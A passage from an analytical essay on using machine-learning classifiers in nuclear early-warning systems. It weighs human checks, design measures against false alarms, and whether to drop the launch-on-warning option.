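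The result changes if the officer has evidence that the classifier did not use. Suppose this evidence lets the officer reject 99 out of 100 false alarms, but also leads them to reject one real attack in 20. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent and the system still detects 94 per cent of attacks. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the classifier's threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate reduced detection to 82 per cent. An officer with separate evidence can therefore do better than a stricter classifier, although the system misses about five more attacks in every hundred than the original classifier would alone.

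Officers bring some knowledge of their own, as Petrov did in 1983 when he reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles, but he would have had the same reason to dismiss a real attack of that size. RSIS adds that a machine's recommendation can seem more objective than a person's, which makes operators under pressure more likely to rely on it. This automation bias would remove even the limited check that an officer's own knowledge provides.

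### Engineering a verdict that people can check

Four design measures could give officers something to check. The table applies them to three past alarms.

| Measure | Mount Hebo, 1979 | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data beside the verdict | Perhaps, if the echoes looked scattered | Probably, though accounts of the picture differ | No, the echoes resembled a Trident's |
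| An "unknown" output | Perhaps, if the speed or angle was odd | Perhaps | Probably not, because the pattern was familiar |
| Tests on past false alarms | Perhaps, given the similar North Dakota case | No similar case known | No similar case known |
| Separate rule-based checks | Yes, if it was a listed rocket body | Yes, with the Sun's position | Yes, if the notice had arrived |

#### Raw data

In November 1979, raw satellite readings revealed that the attack shown on NORAD's screens was test data. The Defense Innovation Unit comes close to requiring access to such readings with its record of data sources, and Sankaran's proposed adviser would go further.

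Raw data take time to read, and officers have only about three minutes. In experiments, richer displays have also made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A warning centre could reduce both problems by having one analyst examine the sensor data independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, while a colleague works with the classifier. The two could compare their conclusions before the team reports a confidence level. This would need more trained staff but little extra time.

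#### An "unknown" output

Machine-learning researchers developed methods of flagging unfamiliar data for many uses besides missile warning. A stricter check wrongly flags more ordinary enemy missiles. The earlier example flagged any rocket whose acceleration was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the familiar averages. If accelerations follow a bell curve, this would label about 1.2 per cent of ordinary enemy missiles "unknown". A limit of two standard deviations would catch more new rockets, but would also flag 4.6 per cent of those missiles.

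If a single attacking missile were labeled "unknown", officers could use up a minute or two looking for other evidence. A few such labels would make no difference in an attack by hundreds of missiles.

#### Tests on past false alarms

If developers train software on earlier false alarms, as Sankaran suggests, they should hold some back for testing, because a classifier will probably recognise the alarms it was trained on. Even if a classifier correctly classified all of 12 famous unseen cases, its true error rate on such events could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Many of the original recordings may not survive, in which case developers would have to simulate them.

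These tests take no time during an alarm. But if developers adjusted the classifier until it dismissed every old false alarm, it could miss a real attack that shared some of the same features. Developers would need to run simulated attacks after each change to check whether detection had fallen.

#### Separate rules

Separate hand-written rules could check a classifier's verdict against the positions of the Sun and Moon, launch notices, the orbital catalogue and an accurate map, much as the gas-plume system checks its learned model. RSIS warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a classifier ignores certain threats. The rules would also help against this, because corrupted training data would not change them.

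Each rule that can cancel an alarm adds to the risk of missing a real attack. If five independent rules each wrongly cancelled 1 per cent of real alarms, the system would lose almost 5 per cent of the attacks it had detected. Having the rules lower the confidence score or attach a note, such as "matches a launch notice", instead of cancelling the alarm avoids most of this loss. Officers then have to spend time weighing the note, and somebody has to keep the notices, catalogue and map up to date.

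### Dropping the option to launch on warning

All of these measures try to prevent a misreading or catch it in time. Removing launch on warning from the war plans would limit the damage if those measures failed, because leaders would retaliate only after a nuclear explosion, as in the Soviet procedure. It is the only safeguard that would work even if nobody discovered what had caused the alarm.

Wright proposed this for the United States in 2015. Supporters of the option argue that Russia could destroy the US ICBMs in their silos with a surprise attack, and that the possibility of a quick launch deters it from trying. Wright replied that even if all 450 missiles were lost, about 1,050 of some 1,500 warheads would remain on submarine missiles, with a combined explosive power about 14,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. He thought it absurd that Russia would be deterred by 1,500 warheads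 but not by 1,050.

His figure is too high because it counts every submarine warhead. Some submarines are always in port, where a surprise attack could destroy them. If a third of the warheads were in port, about 700 would survive. That is still enough to destroy any country, so the argument fails even with the lower figure.

The stronger arguments for keeping the option do not rest on warhead numbers. An enemy might one day learn to find submarines at sea, or destroy the command posts and radio links that carry the president's orders. An attacker could also plan its strike with more certainty if the United States ruled out a quick launch. These are reasons to protect communications and keep the submarines hidden, which would help with or without the option. The arguments carry more weight for a country with few submarines, such as China, than for the United States.

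Officials have also argued that a president should have every option. Wright answered that arms control works by removing options that are too dangerous, as the treaty banning chemical weapons did. Officials have also objected that two countries that had taken their missiles off alert might race to put them back on during a crisis. Wright replied that they would have no reason to do so if their war plans no longer included a launch on warning.

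President Obama had promised to take missiles off high alert, but his 2010 nuclear policy review kept them there. In 2013 his administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch on warning while keeping the capability, and the option remains in US doctrine.

After a change of plan, the president would still have the authority to order a quick launch, and the missiles could still leave their silos within minutes. But STRATCOM's commander would no longer present a quick launch as a prepared choice ten minutes after a suspected launch, and crews would not rehearse it. Russia could not verify the change and might not believe it. The United States would still gain most of the protection against its own false alarms, because that protection does not depend on Russia's trust.

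The Soviet Union offers limited evidence that waiting is workable. According to Podvig, it followed this policy for decades, and nobody attacked it during that time. A country that adopted the same policy would need backups like the Soviet reserve command posts and the Perimeter system. An adversary could still misread protective steps, such as sending up command aircraft.

A country that waited for explosions before launching could more easily accept a stricter classifier, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Under launch on warning, a missed attack could mean losing the ICBMs in their silos. Under a policy of waiting, it would mainly mean that leaders had less time to reach shelter and bombers had less time to take off.
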